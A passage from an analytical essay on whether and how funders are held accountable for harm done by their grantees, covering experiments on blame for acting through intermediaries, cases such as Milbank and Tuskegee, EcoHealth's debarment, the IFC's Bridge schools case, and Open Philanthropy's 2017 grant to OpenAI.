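Liability can also change who funds risky research. Boyer and Laffont describe a model by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman in which retailers share liability for a dangerous product when its manufacturer cannot pay. Rich retailers then prefer to buy from rich manufacturers, while retailers with few assets buy from manufacturers with few assets. People harmed by the poorer firms' products receive little compensation, even though the retailers are also liable.

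Research funding could divide in the same way. A foundation with a large endowment would avoid dangerous projects, and the scientists running them would turn to intermediaries, which have little to lose. In the earlier version of the example grant, scaring away a foundation that insisted on better precautions would raise the expected harm from $50 million to $90 million, because less careful donors would probably take its place. When cautious funders withdraw, risk falls only if the projects stop without them. Even then, society loses if the projects were worth their dangers.

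Making liability depend on control can also discourage funders from supervising the work they fund. The New York rulings share this problem with the early cases on banks. In *Mirabile* (1985), a court held Mellon Bank liable for a clean-up but spared two other lenders that had been less involved in supervising the firms. The ruling gave banks a reason to stop asking about waste.

Congress addressed this in the 1996 law by listing things a lender could do without becoming liable, such as inspecting a site or writing environmental conditions into a loan. Legislators could protect funders that inspect laboratories in the same way. But Bellon found that pollution rose after the law passed, so the freedom to supervise was apparently not enough once banks had less to lose from a spill. A better rule would make a funder liable for a fixed share of the damage whether or not it supervised the work.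 Inspecting the laboratory would then create no extra liability, and it would lower the funder's expected payment by making an accident less likely.

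## Experiments on blame for acting through others

A law that makes funders pay will have little effect if jurors and officials are reluctant to blame them. In experiments, psychologists and economists have usually found that people are lenient toward someone who causes harm through another person. But people are less lenient when they compare this with causing the harm directly.

### A drug company that sells its rights

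In 2005 the drug company Merck sold a smaller firm, Ovation, the rights to two cancer drugs but kept manufacturing them. Ovation raised the prices, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports a series of experiments based on this case.

In the first experiment, 150 people recruited online read about a company, X, that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. One group read that X raised the price to $9. Another read that X sold the rights to company Y, which raised the price to $15. Both groups rated how unethical X had been on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 6.85 when X raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, although patients paid more after the sale.

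A third group read both versions and judged the sale somewhat worse. The same reversal occurred with a story about contaminated building land (165 participants) and one about a polluting power plant (69 participants).

The indirect route always did more harm, so these reversals do not show that people ignore indirectness when they compare the two routes. Paharia and colleagues therefore ran a better test in which the price rose to $9 in every version. Each of 518 Kentucky residents saw one version, and 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw all four. The table gives the average ratings of how unethical X was.

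| Version | People who read one version | People who read all four |
|---|---|---|
| X raises the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| X sells the rights to Y, which raises the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| X sells the rights, knowing that Y will raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| X pays Y to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who read only one version were more lenient toward X whenever Y was involved, even if Y was just following a contract with X. People who read all four were lenient only if they could not tell whether X had known what Y would do. If the people who read all four applied the same standard to a foundation, they would excuse it for what it did not know or control, but not because someone else did the work.

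This is the best evidence that comparison removes the leniency, but it comes from 43 people, too few to rule out a modest remaining difference. Those 43 also lived in a different part of the country from the people who read only one version, so the two columns may differ for reasons other than comparison.

Suspicion about motives also matters. In an experiment with 142 people around Harvard, Paharia and colleagues suggested to some readers that X might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. Readers who considered this before rating X gave it 5.42, compared with 4.40 from those who considered it afterwards. Few foundations make grants to avoid bad publicity, but the CIA had a similar motive when it set up a charity to hide its payments for brainwashing research.

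### Paying a middleman

Economists usually study delegation with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which some players repeatedly either divided the money themselves or hired agents to do it. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and often got almost nothing.

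Delegation does not always leave recipients worse off. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), players chose whether to delegate. Selfish players tended to keep the decision, and those who kept it gave less than the agents did.

*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) tested blame, which neither earlier finding concerns, by adding a bystander who could punish. Player A could divide $10 with player C, or sell player B the right to divide it at a price A chose. B could not refuse the sale and had to keep at least enough of the $10 to cover the price. Player D, the bystander, then decided how much to reduce A's earnings.

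If A kept the whole $10, D took away $5.22 on average. If A sold the game for $10, D took away $4.30, about 18% less. C got nothing in either case, and B had no power to change that. The difference shrank as A took less, and it almost disappeared when A took $7 or less.

Coffman's 64 participants each took a turn as D and set punishments for 27 possible outcomes, some direct and some indirect. They therefore saw both routes and still punished indirect action less, unlike the people who read all four drug-company stories. Participants did the same in a 24-person version that Coffman called the Reflection Treatment. In another of his games, a third party's involvement did not clearly reduce A's punishment, and he concluded that a middleman reduces punishment by creating distance between the wrongdoer and the result.

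### Delegating the choice

In Coffman's game the middleman had little choice, but most grantees have a lot. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied intermediaries who could decide freely. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A fair division gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave players A and B 9 points each and the two C players 1 each. A could choose the division or let B choose. One C player, picked at random, could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

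Each C had to say in advance how they would punish in every possible situation, so they too considered both routes. The table shows the average number of points Cs deducted in the main experiment, which had 144 participants, and in two variants.

| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A let B choose, and B was unfair | 1.31 | 3.96 |
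| A let B choose, and B was fair | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A let a die decide, and the result was unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or let B choose, and B was unfair | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating spared A more than two-thirds of the punishment. The A players seem to have expected this, since only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when somebody could. Delegating also earned them more on average than either division they could have chosen themselves. In a version with ten rounds, the C players did not punish A more harshly with experience, and A players delegated more often in the later rounds.

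The A players who delegated all made the same decision, but they lost five times as many points when B was unfair as when B was fair, which is an example of moral luck.

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring each person's responsibility by how much their action raised the probability of the unfair result. This measure explained the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. In the main experiment, 17% of A players chose the unfair division and another 22% delegated to a B player who chose it, so the probability was 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, because 40% of the B players who were delegated the choice made the unfair one. B's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. By this measure, an A player who delegated was responsible for 1 point of the 61-point increase, or about 2%.

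The C players were harsher than that, giving A about 25% of the total punishment for A and B, perhaps because they misjudged what other players would do or thought that A should have chosen the fair division. When A could not choose the unfair division directly, A's share was about 29% according to the measure and 35% in practice.

The measure produces extreme results for the example grant. Suppose everyone expected the foundation to refuse, and its decision to pay raised the chance of disaster from 0.9 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If a technician then deliberately opened the containment and made a leak certain, the foundation's share of responsibility would be about 0.001%. If the leak happened purely by chance and nobody else had raised the probability, its share would be 100%, because the measure assigns no responsibility to chance. Neither figure would be a sensible basis for compensation,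 but the difference is consistent with the punishments in the table, where A lost more points after leaving the decision to a die than after leaving it to B.

### Longer chains and sponsors

Most research involves more than two parties. *Blame and praise Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024) describes an experiment in which five people voted in turn on how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who could then reward or punish each voter. The recipients mostly based their decisions on how each person voted and whether the vote was pivotal. This suggests that people might accept "someone else would have paid" as a partial excuse but would also care about what the funder chose.

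The person who makes a decision can also receive more blame than the person who carries it out. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) reports an experiment about an oil spill in which people held the company that made the decisions more responsible than the company that implemented them. This is compatible with the Zurich results, because player B was free to choose in that experiment. A foundation that lets scientists design their own experiment is more like player A, while one that specifies the experiment is more like the oil company that made the decisions.

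Researchers have found similar effects outside the laboratory games. *A cross‐cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier survey experiment with 3,600 people, including samples in Hong Kong and South Korea. It found some support for the theory that politicians get less blame for a failed public service if they have contracted it out.

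The closest parallel to funding may be a government that sponsors an armed group. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, asked Americans to respond to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, people blamed a sponsoring state less when a proxy carried out the attack, but they were no less willing to retaliate. Sukin and Hedgecock's own experiment found that attacks a state could deny made US military cadets more likely to favour escalation, but of a milder kind. A funder that escaped blame might likewise still face demands for action. The comparison is limited because a state that sponsors an attack usually wants it to happen.

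An obvious attempt to pass on blame can also backfire. In the dictator game in *Shifting blame*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how the money would be divided. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. A foundation that sent its grantee to explain a disaster could provoke the same reaction.

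### Donors and investors

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people judge a research funder after its grantee caused harm. The closest studies of donors concern credit. Coffman compared two descriptions of the same gift of mosquito nets to pregnant women in Kenya. In one, the donor was buying nets through a charity, and in the other, the donor was giving money so the charity could buy them. Donors earned smaller rewards when the charity's role was more prominent.

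*Receiving credit* (2023) reports a similar result from a four-player game, in which people earned larger rewards for making a fair decision themselves than for delegating it to someone who was fair. If these findings apply to foundations, the public will give them less credit for a grantee's vaccine as well as less blame for a grantee's leak.

Researchers have asked different questions about investors. *Unethical investments* describes two studies, with 218 and 646 participants, that examined who would buy shares in companies that cause social harm. Most people became more willing to buy as the returns rose. Niszczota and Białek (2021), in *The effect of gender and parenting daughters on judgments*, asked 634 people how appropriate it was to invest in such companies, but not how much they would blame an investor for a particular injury.

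Investors can attract blame even if they cause no harm. *Benefiting from misfortune*, by Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, reports four studies in which people blamed those who profited from others' bad luck, for example by betting that a company's shares would fall. The researchers attributed this blame to a belief that such people have wicked desires. A foundation does not profit from a laboratory leak, so it would probably escape this kind of blame, but a drug company that sold the treatment might not.

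### Bias or a real moral difference

Paharia and colleagues consider the leniency irrational because people who read about a single company judged it less harshly for a more harmful act, while people who compared both acts judged the more harmful one more harshly. The researchers warn that juries may be too easy on people who cause harm through others. If they are right, powerful people can escape blame by outsourcing harmful work, as the Zurich students learned to do within an hour.

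But a delegate's free choice may reduce the first person's responsibility, as Hart and Honoré thought. In Zurich, A gave B a genuine chance to be fair, and most B players took it. It seems reasonable to punish A less for that than for choosing the unfair division. A had no such excuse in Coffman's game, because A's price left B unable to help C. Punishment fell by 18% there, compared with 69% in Zurich. Most of the leniency in Zurich may therefore have been a response to B's choice, and a smaller part a response to distance alone. But the two games also differed in other ways, including who did the punishing.

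Experiments can show that people change their minds when they compare two cases, but they cannot settle which judgments are correct. Paharia and colleagues acknowledge that comparison may make people notice something important or give too much weight to whatever is easiest to compare. Whether a middleman's free choice ought to matter is a moral question that larger experiments would not answer.

The results still suggest a useful check for anyone investigating a funder. News coverage of a disaster usually presents one case, as did the experiments in which people read a single story. An investigator could also ask how they would judge the foundation if its own employees had run the grantee's experiment with the same information. If they would judge it more harshly than they do now, they should be able to name something the foundation did not know or could not control in the actual case.

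### From the laboratory to grantmaking

The intermediaries in these experiments did little useful work. Company Y raised a price, and Coffman's middleman passed on an unfair division. Research grantees, by contrast, are supposed to produce knowledge, and any harm they cause is usually accidental. People might be much more forgiving of a foundation that paid for a promising vaccine, or less forgiving if they thought scientists had promised them safety.

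The players who delegated also gained from the harm, whereas a foundation gains nothing when its grantee injures someone. In the Zurich experiment, player A earned 9 points instead of 5 if player B, to whom A had delegated the decision, chose the unfair option.

The stakes in these experiments were small. A Zurich player could earn at most about $22 from the division, and in some of the drug-company experiments the reward for taking part was a candy bar. Nobody knows whether people who fine a selfish stranger a dollar less would be equally lenient after a pandemic.

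The participants also knew exactly who had done what. After a real disaster, people may dispute the cause for years, as they have with COVID-19. The harm in the experiments was certain or fairly likely, but the example grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Someone judging the foundation afterwards would have to imagine how unlikely the disaster had seemed beforehand.

Punishment in a game is also an imperfect measure of blame. In Coffman's main game, 188 of the 844 nonzero punishments left A with exactly $5, the same as the punisher, so some people may have wanted equality more than retribution.

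Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by describing a laboratory leak to several thousand people. They could vary whether a foundation ran the laboratory or only funded it, whether the foundation had seen a safety warning, and whether other donors were ready to take the foundation's place. Some participants would read one version and others would compare several. Participants could rate the foundation's blame separately from how much it should pay, since people may want a rich foundation to compensate victims even if they think it did nothing wrong.

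## What happened to funders after grantees did harm

Funders have faced consequences after harmful projects, but seldom because victims won in court. Four well-documented cases involved an apology, a ban on government money, a parliamentary inquiry and a complaints office. Reporters, campaigners or officials drew attention to each case, so the cases do not show how often grantees do harm that nobody traces back to a funder.

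### The Milbank Memorial Fund and the Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors recruited 427 men with syphilis and 197 without. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", gave them vitamins and aspirin, and tried to keep them from getting real treatment, even after penicillin became widely available. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it.

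The doctors needed autopsies to convince specialists of their findings, and Alabama law required the family's written consent. The Public Health Service could not pay families from its own budget, so it asked the Rosenwald Fund, a Chicago foundation, which refused. It then asked the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation concerned with public health, which agreed in 1935. Milbank paid $50 for each autopsy, and later $100, to cover the burial and the doctors' fees. The historian Susan Reverby, in a commentary for the Milbank Memorial Fund (2022), puts the total at $20,150 for 234 autopsies, an average of $86. (Reverby's earlier study of the men's medical records counted 353 autopsies.)

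Milbank could have learned what it was paying for. The words "untreated syphilis" appeared in its list of grants, and its own journal published an article on the study in 1954. In 1969, one of its staff joined a government panel that recommended continuing the study. Reverby found no record of anyone at the foundation objecting.

Milbank was too close to the people asking for the money. The Surgeon General who requested it had sat on the foundation's advisory board, and Thomas Parran, who later approved the Guatemala experiments, sat on another of its boards for decades. The grant, which paid for burials, also looked safe. The board approved it a month after Milbank dismissed its chief executive, whose campaign for national health insurance had provoked the American Medical Association into threatening a boycott of the Milbank family's milk company.

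Milbank's money was probably a tiny share of the study's budget. But Rosenwald's refusal suggests that Milbank might have been hard to replace, and the researchers knew that other scientists would question their results without autopsies. Reverby asks whether the study would have continued if Milbank had stopped paying and nobody had taken over. Nobody can answer that now, but the possibility that it would have ended shows why a small grant can matter more than its size suggests.

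In 1973 the civil rights lawyer Fred Gray sued the government, Milbank and others for $1.8 billion. He accused Milbank of acting with knowledge or "culpable ignorance" of the danger to the men and their lack of consent. According to a timeline from the Milbank Memorial Fund, the foundation dropped out of the suit that year on jurisdictional grounds, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. The case settled for $10 million in 1974, with no payment from Milbank, and a government programme gave the surviving men lifetime medical care.

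### Why Milbank apologised fifty years later

Once Milbank was out of the lawsuit, nobody with power over it asked for an explanation. Its president at the time, Leroy Burney, had worked on the study as a young officer. When television producers made documentaries about Tuskegee in 1992, a later president suggested writing a paper on the ethical issues, but the board preferred to say nothing. A former president argued that Milbank had only paid for burials, and a retired banker on the board advised, "Don't borrow trouble but be prepared with a statement in reserve." The campaigners who won an apology from President Clinton in 1997 had not asked Milbank to apologize.

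Many descendants did not know that Milbank was involved. Lillie Head, whose father was in the study, leads the descendants' organisation, Voices for Our Fathers Legacy Foundation. She learned of the payments only when Milbank's president phoned her in 2021, according to *New York fund apologizes for role in Tuskegee syphilis study* (Reeves, 2022).

After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, Milbank's own staff began examining the foundation's history. In March 2021 Diane Rowley, the widow of an epidemiologist who had objected to the study in the 1960s, asked whether Milbank had ever apologised. The foundation wrote to the descendants that October and apologised publicly in June 2022. Its president, Koller (2022), wrote that the foundation had caused harm and had been able to turn its back on that harm for fifty years.

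Milbank also gave the descendants' organisation an undisclosed sum, partly for scholarships. Milbank had about $90 million in assets, so it could have afforded a substantial gift, but outsiders cannot judge how generous it was without knowing the amount. None of the men lived to hear the apology, but Head welcomed it and accepted it on the organisation's behalf. The descendants are best placed to judge how much the apology mattered.

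Most of this history comes from Milbank and from a historian it paid, who had also held a Milbank grant as a graduate student. But the account is unflattering and quotes board minutes that the foundation could have kept private.

### EcoHealth's debarment

While EcoHealth was winning in court, the US health department (HHS) cut it off from federal money, partly because EcoHealth had supervised the Wuhan laboratory poorly.

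The case against EcoHealth concerned safety reporting. In 2016 the NIH told EcoHealth to stop work and notify the agency if any of its modified viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. From 2018 it had to do so immediately. EcoHealth's report for the year ending in May 2019 was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. It described an experiment that the agency thought might have exceeded that limit.

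EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the same experiment the year before. NIH experts doubted this and asked for the original laboratory notebooks in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the requests to the Wuhan institute, which did not answer. EcoHealth's contract with the institute also lacked a federally required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) cites all this against EcoHealth, along with its claim that a computer lockout had delayed the report, when the agency's system logs showed no lockout.

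HHS suspended EcoHealth on 15 May 2024 and debarred it on 17 January 2025. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) sets the ban at five years from the suspension, ending on 14 May 2029, though debarments typically last no more than three years. Before the debarment, EcoHealth dismissed its president, Peter Daszak, and offered to accept an independent monitor and give up research on recombinant viruses. The official in charge decided that these changes "came too late" to be believable.

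HHS did not find that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic. Its debarment rules are meant to protect the government from irresponsible recipients, and people who fell ill with COVID-19 received no compensation under them.

The debarment is difficult to dismiss as purely partisan, because several bodies had pressed for action. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) credits evidence that a House subcommittee had uncovered, but the NIH had been asking about the experiment since 2021, and the department's inspector general had published a critical audit in January 2023. The subcommittee's Democrats also criticised EcoHealth's conduct, although they stated in the title of their 2024 staff report that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic.

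The lack of control that helped EcoHealth in court seemed irresponsible to HHS. EcoHealth owed no duty to the pandemic's victims, but it had accepted duties to the government when it took the grant, so the government could punish it for poor supervision even though the public could not.

### The funder above EcoHealth

The NIH also failed to monitor work it had funded. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, a 2023 audit by HHS OIG, covered three awards worth about $8 million, of which EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million to eight other organisations. The audit found that the NIH did not follow up on EcoHealth's late report for nearly two years, gave EcoHealth little guidance on the virus-growth condition, and improperly terminated one of the grants. HHS later acknowledged that the NIH had accidentally left the condition out of the 2017 award.

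The auditors concluded that the agency might have acted sooner to reduce the risks if it had supervised the grant better. They also found that EcoHealth had spent $89,171 improperly, which EcoHealth said it had repaid.

EcoHealth lost its federal funding for five years, and the Wuhan institute, which never contested its debarment, lost its eligibility for ten. The NIH, the funder at the top of the chain, had made some of the same mistakes but received only recommendations. One of the audit's 15 recommendations, which the HHS OIG still lists as open, asks the NIH to define what it means by "immediate" notification. EcoHealth was late by any definition, since it missed its deadline by almost two years.

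### The 2025 executive order on biological research

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that would make penalties like EcoHealth's a standard part of federal funding. It told agencies to add these terms to every life-science grant and contract:

- The recipient agrees that complying with the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
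- The recipient certifies that it does not carry out, take part in or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or other risky life-science research in foreign countries, that breaks the government's rules.
- A violation by a researcher may count as a violation by the researcher's employer.
- A violator may lose its current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

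The word "material" matters because of the False Claims Act. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. If a laboratory won a $3 million grant with a false certification and the government's loss was the whole grant, the laboratory could owe $9 million before penalties.

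Plaintiffs in these cases often struggle to prove that a false statement affected the government's decision to pay. The new clause is meant to settle this in advance, but judges may still ask whether officials actually refuse to pay when they learn of similar violations.

The certification covers what a recipient funds as well as what it does. An organisation in EcoHealth's position would have to certify its subgrants too, and ignorance would be a poor defence if it had recklessly failed to check them. But a private foundation that takes no federal money does not have to certify anything. In the example grant, the laboratory could lose its government grants for breaking the rules, but the foundation would face no penalty. The order did, however, tell officials to propose a way to govern research that receives no federal funding.

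The first enforcement came through the grant system rather than the courts. In mid-2025 the NIH told institutions to look for affected projects, and in July it moved to suspend dozens of pathogen studies, including work on tuberculosis. The White House science office then missed a September deadline for a new policy on which research was too dangerous. Without that policy, institutions could not be sure what they would be certifying. A vague rule with severe penalties may lead them to abandon safe research, and the vagueness would make it harder for a whistleblower to prove that someone had knowingly broken the rule.

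The order adds deterrence but does not compensate people injured by the research, because any damages under the False Claims Act go to the government and the whistleblower.

### The Gates Foundation and PATH's vaccine project

In 2009 the Seattle nonprofit PATH began giving girls in two Indian states a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The Gates Foundation paid for the project. *Trials and tribulations*, an article on the Indian Journal of Medical Ethics' website, reports that the project involved about 23,000 girls aged 10 to 14. GlaxoSmithKline and Merck donated the vaccines, and the Indian Council of Medical Research and the state governments took part. India suspended the project in 2010 after reports that seven of the girls had died.

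The vaccine probably did not cause the seven deaths. Indian investigators attributed most of them to unrelated causes, including drowning, snakebite, malaria and pesticide poisoning. The International Business Times, citing the newspaper *Mint*, reported that an analysis found no common pattern suggesting the vaccine was responsible. (The outlet's figures for the number of participants are far lower than other accounts and seem to be wrong.) Even without vaccination, about 11 of 23,000 girls would die within a year if the annual death rate from all causes were one in 2,000.

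The complaints about consent were stronger. Critics argued that PATH had run a clinical trial while calling it a "demonstration project", and hostel wardens had signed many of the consent forms for girls living away from their parents. Wardens and teachers should not make such decisions simply because they are easier to reach than parents. The girls could have been wronged in this way even if the vaccine only helped them.

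In August 2013, a committee of the Indian parliament accused PATH of serious ethical violations and criticised Indian health officials in *Alleged Irregularities in the Conduct of Studies using Human Papilloma Virus* (2013). According to Down To Earth's *HPV vaccine deaths*, the committee also charged that PATH had bent the rules to secure a market for the vaccines. That motive would fit the manufacturers better than a nonprofit that received the vaccines as a gift. PATH (2013) replied that the committee had disregarded the evidence that the vaccines were safe and had falsely suggested that they might have caused the deaths.

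Critics faulted the Gates Foundation as the funder, but they mainly targeted PATH and the officials. A parliamentary committee could question witnesses and embarrass people, but it could not make an American foundation pay. There seems to be no public record that the foundation compensated any of the families.

Campaigners also went to court with a petition that challenged the approval of the vaccines and the project itself, and raised the deaths and the question of compensation (Supreme Court of India, 2017). The judges first had to decide whether they could use the parliamentary report. In 2018 a larger panel ruled that courts may take notice of such reports, but that nobody may challenge a report's validity in court. No final decision on compensation appears to have followed. An independent medical review of each death and an agreed payment for proven injuries might have helped the families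 more than a long argument about parliamentary privilege.

India launched a nationwide HPV vaccination programme in 2026. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Refuses To Entertain Plea Questioning HPV Vaccine Program* reports that the judges declined to hear a challenge to the programme and said that the general rules on compensation would apply to anyone it harmed. The earlier controversy may have contributed to the long delay before the launch, although cost was also an obstacle. If so, the inquiry harmed some women who went unvaccinated. It could have been right about consent and still encouraged unfounded fears about the vaccine.

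### The International Finance Corporation's complaints office

People harmed by projects of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private investment arm, can complain to a permanent office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The IFC is not a research funder, and research foundations generally lack such an office. The CAO reports to the IFC's board instead of its management. It can mediate disputes, investigate whether the IFC followed its own policies and recommend remedies, but it cannot order the IFC to pay.

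Some complainants have therefore also gone to court. The IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, and the CAO criticised its supervision of the project. Fishermen and farmers, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued in Washington, saying that the plant had damaged the local environment and their livelihoods. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that international organisations have only the limited immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover all commercial activity. Lower courts then dismissed the case because it mainly concerned conduct in India. The Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022, and the plaintiffs won no money.

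### Abuse at Bridge schools

The IFC's investment in Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya, shows what the CAO can achieve. The IFC put $13.5 million into Bridge's parent company in 2013 and 2016. In February 2020, CAO investigators were in Kenya to look into a different complaint about the schools when residents told them that teachers had sexually abused pupils.

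The CAO opened a full investigation and published its findings in October 2023. According to its case record, *Kenya*, the IFC had not considered the risk of child sexual abuse before investing and had failed to monitor it properly afterwards. That risk was foreseeable for an investor in schools for young children. The IFC eventually learned of 23 incidents, 22 of which happened while it was supposed to be supervising the project, according to CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026).

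The CAO recommended that the IFC work with Bridge on a claims process that would offer survivors counselling, health care, legal help and, where appropriate, financial compensation. The IFC had sold its direct stake in Bridge in 2022. The Intercept (2024) reported that the IFC rejected the recommendation for direct payments and agreed to fund support services instead. The IFC's board approved that plan in March 2024, with financial help for survivors only where they needed it to use the services.

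By July 2026, more than six years after the investigators' visit, the main programme was still a preliminary design. The IFC had chosen two United Nations agencies to run it. Since March 2025, the IFC had also supported the four survivors who had complained to the CAO. The survivors reported poor case management and too little guidance on how to get economic help, and the CAO rated the support "Not Effective".

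The IFC reviewed its whole portfolio for similar risks and published guidance on protecting children, which the CAO rated as effective. The investigation may benefit future pupils more than it has benefited the survivors.

Campaigners accuse the IFC of trying to hide the abuse. Bank Information Center's *What does the Bridge Academies case show* criticises a non-disclosure agreement that the IFC signed with Bridge soon after the CAO found evidence of abuse. Devex's *IFC pledges progress in Bridge case, but transparency debates endure* reports that the IFC would not release the full findings of an independent review of how it handled the case. These critics represent or support survivors, but a second official inquiry makes their criticism somewhat more credible. The US government's development lender had also backed Bridge, and its accountability office found in March 2025 that the lender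 had known about the risk of abuse and failed to act, according to Inclusive Development International's *Kenya*.

Oxfam's *Civil Society Representatives' Statement on IFC's Proposed Program Design* welcomed better consultation with survivors but concluded that the programme still fell short of what the IFC owed them.

### The IFC's policy on remedies

In April 2025 the IFC and its sister organisation MIGA, which insures investors against political risk, adopted a three-year trial policy on what to do when their projects harm people. It was the first such policy from a development lender. Under the *IFC/MIGA Interim Approach to Remedial Action* (2025), the companies they support remain responsible for repairing harm. Any contribution from the IFC or MIGA is voluntary and does not count as an admission of liability.

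The IFC expects to contribute mostly through "enabling activities", such as fact-finding, training or a community job centre. It can propose other remedies to its board but sees cash compensation as especially risky. It argues that paying victims could weaken its clients' incentive to prevent harm, make the IFC reluctant to invest in poor and unstable countries, and expose it to open-ended liability.

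The incentive problem is real, but the IFC could reduce it through contracts that require clients to reimburse it for compensating people they harmed. Its other arguments resemble those of the New York judges who dismissed the EcoHealth suits, but they fit this case less well because the survivors of abuse at one chain of schools are a limited group and the IFC could cap its payments. The IFC also says it does not control its clients, yet it promises to use its financial and contractual influence over them. Even without control, that influence is a reason to accept at least some responsibility for what clients do.

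In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the CAO with the World Bank's other accountability offices. According to the World Bank (2026), the new body will report directly to the boards, and active cases will continue as before. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) objects that the boards published the final report on the merger only after approving it and had not yet settled the rules that would protect the new body's independence. More than 50 civil society organisations asked to help choose its head. Their concern is reasonable, because a funder can weaken a complaints office by choosing a leader who will not press difficult cases.

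### The four responses compared

| Response | Speed | Independence | Cost to the funder | Benefit to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology: Milbank | 50 years after exposure | Low: Milbank chose when to act and whom to hire | An undisclosed gift | An apology and scholarships for descendants |
| Debarment: EcoHealth | About 4 years after the NIH first intervened | Mixed: HHS also oversees the NIH | Five years without federal money | None |
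| Public inquiry: Gates and PATH | About 3 years after the suspension | High from the funder, but political | Criticism | No known compensation |
| Complaints office: IFC | Over 3 years to findings; main remedy unfinished after 6 | High in investigating, low in deciding the remedy | Support services and reforms | Poorly rated support for four survivors |

Debarment penalised the funder most heavily but did nothing for victims. Milbank's apology was the only one of the four responses that the victims' representatives openly accepted, but it depended entirely on the foundation's willingness to apologise. The CAO was best at finding out what had happened, but it had to leave the remedy to the organisation it had criticised. None of the four responses combined an independent investigation with the power to make the funder pay.

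The table has only one case of each kind, so it cannot prove that complaints offices work better than inquiries, or that apologies are always slow. The harms also differed greatly, from abuse by known teachers to infection by a virus of disputed origin. The IFC may look slow partly because its complaints office keeps publishing progress reports, while a foundation without such an office can neglect victims without the public finding out.

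These histories also don't show whether any of the responses made other funders more careful. Researchers could study this by comparing injuries and safety spending at similar funders before and after one of them introduced a complaints office. They would have to allow for increased reporting, since a good complaints office uncovers more harm, and recorded injuries might rise at first even as the projects became safer.

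## Accountability mechanisms for philanthropic AI funders

Research meant to make AI safer can harm people who have nothing to do with it. A grantee might speed up the development of dangerous systems, publish a method that criminals use, or run a test that affects computers outside the experiment. Its staff might also leave to build the kind of AI the funder feared. There are real examples of each, though in most of them the harm is disputed or small.

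### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. As part of the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI listed him among its directors about a year later. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and it wanted to influence how the laboratory approached safety.

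Critics say the grant helped an organisation that sped up AI progress and so left the world less time to prepare. OpenAI later built some of the most capable AI systems in the world, but it is unclear how much the grant contributed, since OpenAI had significant money from other sources. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant recalled that Sam Altman of OpenAI had been keen for Open Philanthropy to join but relaxed about a refusal. A commenter also said OpenAI would have existed without the grant.

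*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a 2017 blog post, criticizes the grant on different grounds, arguing that the endorsement of a respected safety funder mattered more to OpenAI than the cash. By the blogger's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the endorsement reassured recruits or later donors, Open Philanthropy contributed more than its share of OpenAI's budget suggests, but nobody has measured that effect.

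The benefits are just as hard to prove. The forum commenter wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that it is difficult to show what any single board member changed. The claims that the grant did harm and that it made OpenAI safer are therefore both unproven.

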